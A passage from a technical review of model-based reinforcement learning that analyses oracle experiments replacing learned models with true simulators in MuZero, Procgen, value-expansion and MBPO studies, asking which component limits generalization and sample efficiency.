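and cannot separate transition errors from reward errors. With the simulator, more simulations gave higher scores in every task but Hero. The gains were small, however: at 25, 125 and 625 simulations, the median was only about 2 points above the baseline. Since the baseline used the learned model at its standard number of simulations, even these 2 points include the effect of changing the amount of search.

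The agents were playing the tasks on which they had trained, and some had little left to gain, so the results do not show that the learned models were nearly perfect. The Sokoban agent already solved 96 percent of its puzzles, so no oracle could have raised its score by more than about 4 percent. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) suggest one possible explanation for the weak effect of search at test time, which is that the policy prior may have converged to the best policy, leaving planning nothing to add.

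A good value function and policy prior can hide errors in an agent's transition model that would otherwise make its search fail. In their experiments, He and colleagues trained MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, and saved the networks at several points in training. They then removed the value function from the search and estimated the value of each new node by playing random actions inside the model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search with the learned model improved on the policy prior, but search with the true model improved on it by much more. When they also replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

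MuZero's value function and policy prior take internal states as input, whereas a simulator produces game states. Hamrick and colleagues describe the encoder and the output networks in their appendix, but they don't explain there or in the main text how a simulated state reaches them. The search probably turned each simulated state into an observation and passed it through the encoder. That would be a mild intervention, because the value function and policy prior learn from encoded observations as well as from states that the transition model predicts. Alternatively, the search may have taken only the rewards from the simulator and kept the learned internal states. The values at the end of each path would then still depend on learned transitions, and the experiment would underestimate the headroom. But the paper describes the value function as the only learned component in use when the simulator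 is combined with breadth-first search, which fits the first reading. The encoder would also be in use under that reading, so an encoder error would look like a value error.

### What a simulator can leak

Most gains were small, but in Ms. Pacman the agent more than doubled its score with the simulator and 625 simulations. Ghosts sometimes become edible for a short time, and the player needs to know when that time will end. The agent often can't tell, because it sees only the last four frames and has no memory. The simulator contains the timer, so an agent that searches with it can chase a ghost until the last safe moment. Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gain may therefore be larger than any realistic model could achieve.

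Some of the headroom in such a game comes from correcting predictions that the agent could have made correctly from what it had seen, and only this part is evidence of a faulty transition model. The rest comes from hidden information. Suppose that, given the last four frames, a ghost is equally likely to stay edible for one more step or for five. A perfect model of the agent's observations would give each outcome a probability of one half, but the simulator contains the ghost's actual timer value, so it always produces the correct outcome. An experimenter could remove this advantage by drawing a new timer value before each simulation from all the values that fit the observed frames.

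Random events, such as the ghosts' moves in Minipacman, can leak in a similar way. Searching on an exact copy of the game, including the state of its random-number generator, reveals the moves the ghosts are about to make. Giving each copy a new random seed prevents this but may cause another problem, because MuZero's search stores the result of each action the first time it tries it and reuses that result in later simulations. This is harmless with MuZero's deterministic model, but with random ghosts the search would treat one sampled move as certain and could build a long plan around it. The paper does not mention how its simulator search handled either problem.

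### The collapse under breadth-first search

In the third test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignores the policy prior. It scores each action by the best outcome found below it, whereas MuZero uses the average, and it picks the action with the highest score rather than the most visits. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, whether it used the learned model or the simulator.

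The simulator result is the more informative of the two. The transitions and rewards were correct and the policy prior was not in use, so the value function is the most likely cause of the poor performance. The same value function had worked well with the simulator under Monte Carlo tree search, but the two searches evaluate different states. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its simulations on actions that the policy prior favours, which lead to states like those in the training data. Breadth-first search also evaluates states reached by actions that the agent almost never takes, and the value function has had little training on those states.

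Suppose one of Minipacman's five actions is worth 10 points, and the value function estimates it correctly. The other four are each worth 4, but the agent has rarely tried them, and their estimates are 1, 3, 5 and 12. Breadth-first search chooses the action with the estimate of 12 and loses 6 points. If the policy prior gives that action a probability of 0.01, Monte Carlo tree search will probably never find out about the inflated estimate. After ten simulations, the exploration term for an untried action with this probability is only 1.25 × 0.01 × √10, or about 0.04, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. (The policy prior can protect the search from errors in a learned transition model in the same way.)

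This explanation fits the evidence, but the test changed several things at once. Taking the best outcome instead of the average would favour overestimated states even if the policy prior were still in use. In two of the control tasks, breadth-first search may also have missed most of the possible actions. The agents chose among five settings for each controllable dimension, which gives 15,625 combinations in Cheetah, with six dimensions, and about 480 trillion in Humanoid, with 21. If the search treated each combination as a separate action, 625 simulations could not try every first action, and the search could fail even with a perfect value function. This problem does not arise in Minipacman. A cleaner experiment would keep Monte Carlo tree search, the simulator and the value function, and replace only the policy prior with equal probabilities.

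### New mazes

All the swaps so far were tested on the tasks the agents had trained on. To study off-distribution failure, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on fixed sets of 5, 10 or 100 randomly generated mazes. They then tested these agents on new mazes from the same generator and on the game's standard maze, which its designers drew by hand to resemble the one in Ms. Pacman. For comparison, agents trained on an unlimited supply of generated mazes scored 320 points on that type of maze, and agents trained on the standard maze scored 499 on it.

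With the learned model, scores on both types of maze rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. Searching with the simulator gave better results, and the improvement was greatest for agents trained on the fewest mazes. But scores levelled off far below those of the directly trained agents, and were lower at 3,125 simulations than at 125. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this late decline to errors in the value function and policy prior, since the simulator makes no errors. If the search stored one random ghost move per action, that could also have contributed, because a larger search would make longer plans that depend on the same lucky ghost moves.

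In a statistical analysis of MuZero's scores with the true simulator, the number of training mazes accounted for about three times as much of the variation as the number of search simulations, over the ranges tested. Extra training mazes improve the encoder, the value function and the policy prior, while giving MuZero the simulator does not change these components.

### Whether planning alone can generalize

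Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning alone is not enough for strong generalization. The comparison between the simulator agents and the directly trained agents on new mazes supports this. If wrong transitions and rewards had been the only problem, the simulator should have closed most of the gap, but it did not. They add that if the value function and policy do generalize, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

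The experiment does not identify which of the remaining parts was at fault. It did not test a value oracle or a better policy prior in the new mazes, and the encoder may have represented unfamiliar mazes badly. The paper reports no matching test in the training mazes, so it does not show whether the simulator helps more in new mazes than in familiar ones. Agents trained on fewer mazes gained more from the simulator, but this is only indirect evidence that it helps more in new mazes.

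The comparison is also demanding because, on the standard maze, the simulator agents were compared with agents that had trained on that maze. Planning could have helped the simulator agents substantially even if they did worse than those agents.

These agents also used only one of many planning algorithms, MuZero's tree search. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* that, in principle, tree search with a correct model finds the best action if it has enough time. The practical issue is how quickly it can overcome misleading outputs from the networks, which depends on its settings.

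In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents in 8×8 mazes with two walls, each with a gap, and then moved the gaps. The search had a correct model of the changed maze, but the value function and policy prior were out of date. An agent in front of a gap that has closed still has a high value estimate for its position. Bumping into the wall carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was, so only discounting lowers the estimate. With a discount of 0.95, the estimate halves only after 14 bumps in a row on an imagined path. A search that spreads its simulations over many paths may never follow one that far.

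Tamassia and Böhmer set the exploration constant c to zero, which removes the policy prior from the selection rule and makes the search follow its current best estimate much deeper. They also kept the relevant part of the search tree from one move to the next, and they blocked any action that returned to a state already on the path, so bumping into the closed gap once was enough to rule it out. Each change helped only modestly on its own, but with all three the agents acted almost optimally on a small search budget, without retraining. In these mazes, better planning compensated for outdated networks. The result may not carry over to Minipacman, where the ghosts move, exact states seldom repeat, and the agent has to collect food all over the maze rather than reach one fixed goal.

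Pettet and colleagues found another way to limit the damage from outdated values. They ran a tree search with an up-to-date model and random play in place of a value function, and brought in the old action values only after the search had finished. The agent picks the action with the highest

α · Q_old(s, a) + (1 − α) · G(s, a)

where G is the average return that the search found and α is a weight between 0 and 1. An error in the old values can still affect the final choice, but it cannot direct the search into the wrong part of the tree. On four small control and grid tasks with changed dynamics and limited time for each decision, this beat both AlphaZero and tree search without the old values. AlphaZero also combines a model with old value estimates, so part of its disadvantage came from how it used them.

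Hamrick and colleagues' maze test therefore establishes less than they conclude. With MuZero's search and up to 3,125 simulations, correct transitions and rewards did not make up for networks trained on too few mazes. This evidence comes from one small game, and the rest of the study trained and tested each agent on the same task. Most of those tasks were deterministic and fully observable. Experiments on Procgen, a collection of games with procedurally generated levels, test generalization on a wider range of games.

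## Model-based agents on unseen procedurally generated levels

Procgen is a collection of 16 Atari-like video games in which a program randomly generates each level's layout of walls, enemies and rewards, along with its colours and backgrounds. Since the supply of levels is practically unlimited, researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on other levels from the same generator. An agent that has only memorized its training levels will do badly on the new ones.

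*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) distinguishes procedural generalization from task generalization. In procedural generalization, the rules stay the same but the layout or appearance changes, as in a new maze where walls still block the way and coins still earn points. In task generalization, the physics and objects are familiar but the reward function is new, as when a robot arm that has learned to pick up an object must now push it. An accurate transition model is still accurate on a new task, but the reward predictor and value function were trained on the old tasks' rewards.

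### Learning a model and planning with it

Anand and colleagues trained several agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game at the hard setting, for 30 million frames per game. They then tested the agents on unseen levels without further training. For each game they computed (score − min) / (max − min), using reference scores from Procgen's designers, and averaged the results over the 16 games.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Drop |
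|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Q-learning + model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Q-learning + model + reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| MuZero + self-predictive representations | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

These are medians over three training runs, or five for MuZero with and without reconstruction. The best earlier method scored 0.485 on unseen levels after 200 million frames.

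Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a). The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Anand and colleagues made their Q-learning agent as similar to MuZero as they could, with the same code, network architecture and replay method. It computes Q as a predicted reward plus the discounted value of a predicted next state, but it learns to predict only one step ahead. The agent in the second row learns a value-equivalent model that predicts five steps ahead, as MuZero's does, but never uses it to search.

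This middle agent separates the benefit of learning a model from the benefit of planning with it. The model and the value function share an encoder, so training the model also changes the internal states that the value function receives. That alone raises the score on unseen levels from 0.36 to 0.45, and full MuZero adds another 0.05. About two thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning therefore comes from learning the model and a third from planning.

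The 0.05 difference doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two agents differ in several ways. MuZero chooses its actions by search during training, so it visits different states and learns from different data. It also computes its value targets differently and trains a policy prior, which the Q-learning agent lacks and which also shapes the shared encoder. It then searches again at test time. The variants that Hamrick and colleagues built for single tasks separate some of these uses of search, but the Procgen comparison has none. The whole 0.05 could come from better training data, with search at test time adding nothing. To find out, an experimenter could train both agents on the same recorded games and then test MuZero with and without search.

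Planning also did not reduce the drop in score from training to unseen levels. MuZero's score drops by 0.22, compared with 0.15 for both the plain Q-learning agent and the Q-learning agent with a model. MuZero still scores higher than both on unseen levels because its training score is high enough to outweigh the larger drop.

### Training the model on later observations

The other agents in the table have an additional self-supervised loss, which compares the model's predictions with what the agent observes later. With reconstruction, a decoder turns the predicted internal state into an image, and the loss is the average error over all pixels plus the error of the worst pixel. The contrastive loss trains the model to make predictions that are closer to the encoding of the real later frame than to encodings of other frames. Self-predictive representations (SPR) also train the model to make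 predictions close to the real frame's encoding, but without comparing them with other frames. With the contrastive loss, MuZero matched after 10 million frames the score that it otherwise reached after 30 million.

The losses behind these gains also train the encoder, which every other part of the agent depends on, so the gains don't measure how much a better transition model alone would help. Reconstruction raised the score of the Q-learning agent with a model by 0.09, slightly more than the 0.07 it added to MuZero, although the Q-learning agent never plans.

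Anand and colleagues have some evidence that MuZero's model was poor. They trained a separate decoder, which did not influence the agent, to turn MuZero's internal states into images. In Chaser, the internal states kept the player's exact position for the current frame but lost it when the model predicted ahead. With the reconstruction loss, they kept it over several predicted steps. On unseen Chaser levels, MuZero scored 0.24, while the Q-learning agent that had a model but did not search with it scored 0.68, as we would expect if planning with a bad model hurts performance.

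Reconstruction left the median Chaser score at 0.24, even though the decoded predictions looked better, while the contrastive loss and SPR each raised it to 0.89. MuZero scored only 0.28 on its training levels in this game, so its low score had little to do with new levels. Jumper is a better example of failed generalization, because MuZero's score fell from 0.75 on training levels to 0.32 on unseen ones. With reconstruction, it fell only from 0.87 to 0.77. In Maze, MuZero's score fell from 0.58 to −0.25, which is below the reference minimum, and none of the three losses raised it above zero.

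### The number of training levels

Anand and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. The scores on unseen levels were:

| Training levels | MuZero | + reconstruction | + contrastive loss | + SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Plain MuZero scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on its training levels in all four cases. Its drop on unseen levels shrank from 0.66 with ten training levels to 0.03 with an unlimited supply, although the algorithm stayed the same. This agrees with the Minipacman maze test, where extra training mazes mattered more than extra search.

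The additional losses help more with a hundred levels, where they add between 0.11 and 0.18, than with ten, where they add at most 0.06. A plausible reason is that a model trained on only ten levels can predict the next frame by recognizing the level, without learning rules that carry over to other levels. However, the results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single run per agent, except the 0.93, which is the median of two. With 500 levels, runs of MuZero with reconstruction ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so small differences between single runs mean little. The comparison also leaves out the Q-learning agents, so we don't know whether the benefit of planning also depends on the number of levels.

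### New reward functions

Anand and colleagues tested task generalization on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its ML-10 benchmark has 10 training tasks and ML-45 has 45, and both test the agent on tasks it has not trained on. The agents trained on camera images for 50 million frames. They also received their recent rewards as input, which could help them identify the current task.

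| Success rate | MuZero | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| ML-10, training tasks | 97.6% | 85.2% |
| ML-10, new tasks | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| ML-45, training tasks | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ML-45, new tasks | 17.7% | 10.8% |

MuZero did better on new tasks, but both agents failed most of the time. The self-supervised losses that had helped on Procgen did not help here. With reconstruction, MuZero succeeded on 25.0 percent of attempts at new tasks in ML-10 and 18.5 percent in ML-45, and the other two losses lowered both figures. ML-45 has only five test tasks, so a single task can move the average by up to 20 points.

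A perfect transition model might not have changed much, because MuZero would still search for states that the old tasks rewarded. Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The training data cover mainly states that matter for the old tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere. Value-equivalent training may also favour features useful for the old tasks. The agent sees only its last 15 frames, which may be too few to identify the task. When it trains further on a new task, it still has to discover what earns reward. The study did not test these explanations separately.

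Giving the planner its objective directly avoids relying on an outdated reward predictor. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a transition model without rewards. Their planner picks actions that minimize the distance between the predicted internal state and the encoding of a goal image. To make the agent flee from a pursuer instead, they reversed the sign of this distance without retraining anything. The agent escaped more often than one using the only competing method that could attempt the new task.

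An agent with the correct objective can still fail if its model has learned only what the old task needed. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes a model trained on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The model did poorly on Avoid-T, which requires only ordinary movement in two dimensions, even though each state and each action was familiar. This fits Anand and colleagues' suggestion about biased training data.

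### An oracle experiment for unseen levels

Anand and colleagues' comparisons all add or remove parts of the learning process. They never gave an agent the true transitions, rewards or values on the unseen levels, so their results don't show which of these predictions failed there. MuZero's drop of 0.22 could come entirely from either inaccurate value estimates on new layouts or wrong transition predictions.

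Measuring the model's prediction error on new levels would be easier than running an oracle experiment, but it would not show which component is at fault. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two model-based agents in one room of a four-room gridworld and measured their one-step errors in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. When the agents observed their coordinates, the errors grew, especially for coordinates far outside the training range. When they observed their distances to nearby obstacles, the errors were much more stable. An apparent failure of the transition model can therefore be a problem with its input. Mesbah and Wu leave the question of which part of the agent is most responsible to future work.

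The missing experiment would test a trained MuZero agent on two sets of levels, one from training and one unseen. On both sets, the experimenter would replace the transitions, rewards and values, first one at a time and then in combination. Every version of the agent would have the same search budget and play the same levels.

Comparing the headroom on training and unseen levels shows how much of the drop in score between them a swap removes. Suppose true transitions raise the score from 0.72 to 0.74 on training levels and from 0.50 to 0.62 on unseen ones. The headroom is 0.02 on training levels and 0.12 on unseen ones, so correct transitions remove 0.10 of the 0.22 drop.

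Each swap needs a different set-up. To use true transitions, the experimenter copies the game at every search node, gives each copy a new random seed, and passes the encoder an image of the resulting state along with the 14 preceding frames. To use true rewards, the experimenter runs a copy of the game alongside the learned model and takes from it only the rewards for the imagined actions. The simulator has no value function, but the experimenter can estimate values by using the agent's own policy to play many games to the end from a copied state.

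In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a swap of this kind on two familiar tasks. They replaced only the learned transitions of an image-based planner and kept its encoder, cost function and search budget. The success rate rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent on a cube-moving task but fell from 87.7 to 85.5 percent on a two-room navigation task. Most of the remaining failures were search failures. In 127 of 139 failed cube episodes and 86 of 87 failed navigation episodes, no candidate in either of the two recorded planning rounds would have reached the goal.

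The experiment on unseen levels should also include a better planner, because a weak search could hide the benefit of true transitions. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) includes such a test with a real robot arm. The planner failed every time at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, but the same model and planner succeeded in 80 percent of trials when the experimenters supplied a picture of the intermediate grasp as a first goal.

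### Test-time search on unseen levels

Test-time search looks more useful in recent studies than it did in the Minipacman test, at least for navigation. Sobal and colleagues trained their planner and five methods without search on data from random movements in small mazes. On a single fixed maze, all six methods reached the goal in at least 97 percent of trials. After training on five mazes, only the planner still succeeded reliably on new ones. Search was slow, taking 13.4 seconds per episode in a simpler two-room task, compared with 0.12 seconds for one of the other methods. The comparison is also between whole agents, because the planner has no policy that could act without search.

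*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses the same planner in larger mazes, with 25 layouts for training and 20 for testing. It adds a second planner that sets intermediate goals for the original one. The second planner uses its own transition model, which predicts about ten steps at once. HIQL is one of the policies without search.

| Distance to goal (grid cells) | One-level planner | Two-level planner | HIQL |
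|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 9–12 | 84% | 95% | 73% |
| 13–16 | 44% | 83% | 48% |

The researchers also varied how many action sequences the planners tried and how far ahead they looked. At medium distances, the one-level planner needed much more computation to match the two-level planner. At the longest distances, the one-level planner did no better than HIQL in this table, although elsewhere the paper gives its success rate as 63 percent. The two-level planner's advantage does not come from search alone, because it also has an additional transition model. Model size does not seem to explain the advantage either, since a one-level planner with a model of similar total size succeeded in 59 percent of trials at the longest distances.

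*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that plan before they act in unseen gridworlds. Focusing the planning on the relevant parts of the state improved generalization. But most agents that generate their own intermediate goals accepted some they could never reach, and they performed better after learning to recognize and reject them.

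Extra computation can help even an agent without a separate model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a Sokoban agent that appears to have learned a search procedure inside its network. On handcrafted levels with a corridor that a box could block, the agent needed more "thinking steps" before moving when the corridor was longer. Researchers cannot substitute an oracle in the usual way because this agent has no separate transition model to replace.

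The amount of search needed depends on the agent and the task. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller search budgets that gave about the same success as the full budget on familiar tasks. The budgets they chose ranged from 3.3 to 80 percent of the full one. A budget tuned on training levels may therefore be wrong for new ones.

More candidates also don't help if they all lead to the same result. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy in simulated kitchens proposed eight candidate actions at a time. In 82 percent of the tested states, all candidates had the same outcome. Compared with choosing at random, choosing with the learned value function lowered the success rate by 1.66 percentage points. Choosing with knowledge of the outcomes raised it by only 1.40 points over random choice,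 and that gain was uncertain.

*Twin* (2026) describes an agent that builds its model during the test. The agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. It writes a program that simulates the game, checks that the program reproduces every move so far, and searches in it for the shortest route to the goal. If the real game departs from the prediction, the agent stops and corrects the program. It completed 179 of 183 levels, compared with 148 without its loop of checking, exploring and planning. This ablation removes more than search, so the 31 additional levels reflect the effect of the whole loop. Identifying the goal was harder than learning the dynamics, because every move reveals something about the dynamics but only a completed level confirms the goal. The agent's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed.

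## True dynamics inside Dyna-style and value-expansion training

An oracle can help an MBPO agent only during training, so researchers have the simulator generate the training experience that the learned model would otherwise generate. If the agent learns no faster, a more accurate model would not have helped it, at least with the same settings.

### Putting the simulator in the loop

The procedure is the same for most algorithms of this kind:

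1. Draw a state from the buffer of real experience.
2. Reset a copy of the simulator to that state.
3. Let the current policy choose an action and advance the simulator by one step. For a longer rollout, repeat this.
4. Use the resulting rewards and next states wherever the algorithm would have used the model's predictions.

Simulators usually start episodes only from their own initial states. For their MBPO experiments, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed the DeepMind Control Suite's reset procedure to accept any state. The experimenter must also store the full physical state if the agent's observations omit part of it. The simulator can reproduce every stored state because the agent visited it, but it can't always reproduce a state generated by a learned model.

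These experiments usually measure sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of real experience, by plotting return against the number of real steps. They don't count simulated steps, so the oracle gives an agent extra correct data without adding to its step count.

### Value expansion

MBPO adds imagined transitions to the training data. Value expansion instead uses a short imagined rollout to improve the estimate of Q(s, a) for a state that the agent really visited. Starting from state s₀ and action a₀, it follows the current policy for H steps and computes

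Qᴴ(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + Σ γᵗ [rₜ − α log π(aₜ | sₜ)] + γᴴ V̂(s_H)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to H − 1. The term with α is SAC's bonus for randomness, and V̂(s_H) is the critic's estimate for the last state of the rollout. With H = 0, Qᴴ is just the critic's own estimate, and the algorithm reduces to plain SAC. MuZero's value target has a similar form, but its rewards come from a stored game.

An agent can use Qᴴ in two places. In critic expansion, it goes into the critic's training target,

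r + γ · [Qᴴ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where r and s′ come from a real transition, so that errors in the model enter only from the second step on. In actor expansion, the critic learns as usual, but the actor shifts towards actions with a high Qᴴ. To find the direction of that shift, training has to differentiate Qᴴ through every step of the rollout, which requires a differentiable simulator.

*Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) compared critic expansion using a learned model to critic expansion using the true simulator. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023) added actor expansion and tested possible causes of the results. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to games with discrete actions.

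All three papers use five control tasks in Brax, a physics simulator that runs on graphics processors: InvertedPendulum, Cartpole SwingUp, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The horizons H are 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30, and the learned model is an ensemble of networks like MBPO's. The 2024 paper adds Breakout, Freeway, Asterix and Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, with horizons up to 10. For these games the agent is DQN, a deep Q-learning method. It has no actor, so it can use only critic expansion.

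### Small gains from true dynamics

When critic expansion used the simulator, performance on the Brax tasks usually improved with each additional step up to about five, though by less each time. Beyond five steps, it stayed level or fell. At its peak, the final return (interquartile mean across tasks) was about 20 percent higher than with either plain SAC or the learned model. On MinAtar, critic expansion with true dynamics didn't help at any horizon, and long horizons sometimes reduced performance.

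Actor expansion did not reach a higher final return with the simulator than with the learned model, and it learned slightly more slowly. At long horizons, even with true dynamics, training became unstable and the agent found no good policy on most tasks.

In the 2022 experiments, long rollouts with the learned model badly damaged performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while rollouts with the simulator did well. Palenicek and colleagues concluded that more accurate models would make value expansion more efficient. But in the 2023 experiments, the learned model and the simulator produced very similar learning curves for most tasks. The gap between them depends on which learned model is tested, so a change in that model or its training could explain the different results.

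Palenicek and colleagues also tested Retrace, a method that needs no model. It builds its H-step target from stored sequences of real transitions. An older policy chose the actions in those sequences, so Retrace gives less weight to what followed an action that the current policy would rarely choose. Its results were close to those of critic expansion with the learned model, which suggests that most of what the learned model contributes is available from stored data. Retrace was also much cheaper. On HalfCheetah, with the simulator supplying the rollouts for both kinds of expansion, the training times were:

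| Horizon H | Critic expansion | Actor expansion | Retrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| 1 | 3 h 15 min | 30 h | 41 min |
| 5 | 13 h | 100 h | 50 min |
| 10 | 25 h | 168 h | 52 min |
| 30 | 77 h | – | 1 h 30 min |

### Why the gains stop

In theory, critic expansion should keep improving well beyond five steps. With true dynamics, the only errors in Qᴴ come from random variation in the sampled actions and from the critic's error at the last state, which is multiplied by γᴴ. The HalfCheetah agent used γ = 0.95. If its critic were 5 points too high everywhere, Qᴴ would be 3.9 points too high after five steps and 1.1 after thirty. Most of the improvement should therefore come after five steps, where the gains stopped.

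One possible cause is variance in the targets. SAC's policy is stochastic, so two rollouts from the same state give different targets. To measure this variance, Palenicek and colleagues took 25 checkpoints from one SAC training run. At each checkpoint, they drew 10,000 state-action pairs from the buffer and computed 100 targets per pair at every horizon. The variance increased by orders of magnitude as the horizon grew.

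Two further experiments indicate that this variance does not explain the plateau. One replaced SAC with DDPG, which has a deterministic policy. The simulator is also deterministic, so longer rollouts add no variance, yet the gains shrank in the same way. The other kept SAC but averaged each target over 30 rollouts for critic expansion and 10 for actor expansion. The learning curves looked much the same.

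Another possible cause is the gradients, which determine how training changes each network's weights. In actor expansion on HalfCheetah, they exploded from a horizon of 3 with the simulator, but only from 20 with the learned model. Differentiating through a rollout multiplies the sensitivities of all its steps, so the product can become very large. HalfCheetah's feet hit the ground, and such contacts can make the true dynamics change abruptly. The learned model may have smoothed over these changes, which would make it less accurate but easier to train through. Exploding gradients plausibly explain why actor expansion gets worse at long horizons, but they don't explain the results for critic expansion, where gradients stayed within a normal range.

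The discount factor does not seem responsible either. The gains shrank at every value the team tried, although they tested this only on InvertedPendulum, one of the simplest tasks.

The remaining possible explanation is the critic. If it is accurate, even a perfect model has little to correct. In the checkpoint experiment, the average target was nearly the same at every horizon, so the critic's estimates were about right on average. But errors of opposite sign in different states can cancel in an average, and longer horizons did bring the targets closer to the true distribution of returns, measured with 300-step rollouts.

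If this explanation is right, we can also conclude less from the result about off-distribution failure. The agents were trained and tested on the same tasks, and their critics learned from the same buffers that supplied the start states. In an unfamiliar maze, the critic may be very inaccurate, and a long rollout with true dynamics could then correct much more error.

### Does a perfect model always help a Dyna-style agent?

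Palenicek and colleagues excluded Dyna-style agents from their experiments because they considered it "trivial to realize" that such agents can benefit arbitrarily from a perfect model. These agents treat imagined and real transitions alike, so a perfect model amounts to an unlimited supply of real experience.

In *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) found that imagined rollouts of the current policy were extremely effective with the true dynamics and far less so with an imperfect learned model. However, adding good trajectories planned with the true dynamics to the agent's data often helped little. They suggest that even with correct transitions, the agent has to see bad actions as well as good ones to learn the difference.

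The choice of states matters too. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling's *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018) gave a DQN agent a perfect copy of the emulator in six Atari games. After every real step, the agent generated 100 simulated steps from states it had recently visited and trained on the combined data. The main comparison was with a DQN agent that made the same number of updates using only real data.

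When the 100 simulated steps were split into one-step rollouts, the agent with the perfect model did little better than the agent with only extra updates, except in Seaquest. Both agents outperformed ordinary DQN, so a comparison with DQN alone would have made the model seem very useful. Longer rollouts with the same 100-step budget helped much more, bringing the agent close to the performance of a DQN agent with 100 times as much real experience.

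In a one-step rollout, the agent tries a new action in a state it has already visited. A long rollout also takes it to states it has not yet reached, which is closer to new experience. Palenicek and colleagues' remark therefore holds for a perfect model that the agent can use without restriction, but not necessarily for one used only for single steps from stored states.

When Holland and colleagues replaced the emulator with a learned model, whose errors accumulate, medium-length rollouts usually did best. In Space Invaders, the learned model had trouble predicting bullets and gave no advantage over extra updates at any rollout length.

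### MBPO with a perfect one-step model

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared plain SAC with a version of MBPO that uses one-step rollouts, on six tasks from OpenAI Gym and fifteen from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both collections use the MuJoCo physics engine and contain similar tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk. One-step rollouts were enough to match the original MBPO's results in Gym.

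On the Gym tasks, MBPO learned at least as fast as SAC. But on six of the Control Suite tasks (seven according to the follow-up paper), it never did better than a random policy, while SAC learned normally. Aligned Latent Models, another Dyna-style agent, failed on the same six tasks, but it too learned well without its imagined data.

A search for better settings covered 174 combinations on two of the failing tasks, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, in 441 training runs. Some settings reduced the model's prediction error, but none led to consistent learning.

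The two researchers then replaced the model with the simulator and left all other settings unchanged. They tested six Control Suite tasks, including some where MBPO had already done reasonably well. With the perfect model, the agent learned even on tasks where it had failed completely. Yet it did not consistently outperform SAC in four of the six tasks, and it did worse on the hopper, a one-legged jumping robot.

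Replacing MBPO's learned model with the oracle greatly improved performance on the tasks where MBPO had failed, so the learned model had much room for improvement there. Even with a perfect model, however, MBPO was often not worth using instead of SAC.

Keeping the settings unchanged isolates the effect of the model, but it also limits what a perfect model can do, because the agent was designed around a flawed one. MBPO uses short rollouts to limit the effect of model errors, a precaution that a perfect model does not need. Holland and colleagues' results suggest that longer rollouts might have helped considerably.

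### Two faults in the learned model

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, investigated why the learned model had failed. They trained a SAC agent on humanoid-stand and stored its experience, then gradually fed this data to MBPO's model as if the agent were collecting it. This gave the model good data throughout and let them study its training without interference from a failing policy.

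The first fault was in the predicted rewards. MBPO trains one set of networks to predict both the state and the reward, with a single loss that combines all the errors. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, while state variables can be much larger. If the prediction is off by 3 for one velocity and by 0.5 for the reward, a simple squared error adds 9 to the loss for the velocity and 0.25 for the reward, so training mostly improves the velocity prediction. MBPO's loss also scales errors by a predicted variance, which could offset this imbalance, but the predicted rewards still clustered near zero when the real ones were much higher.

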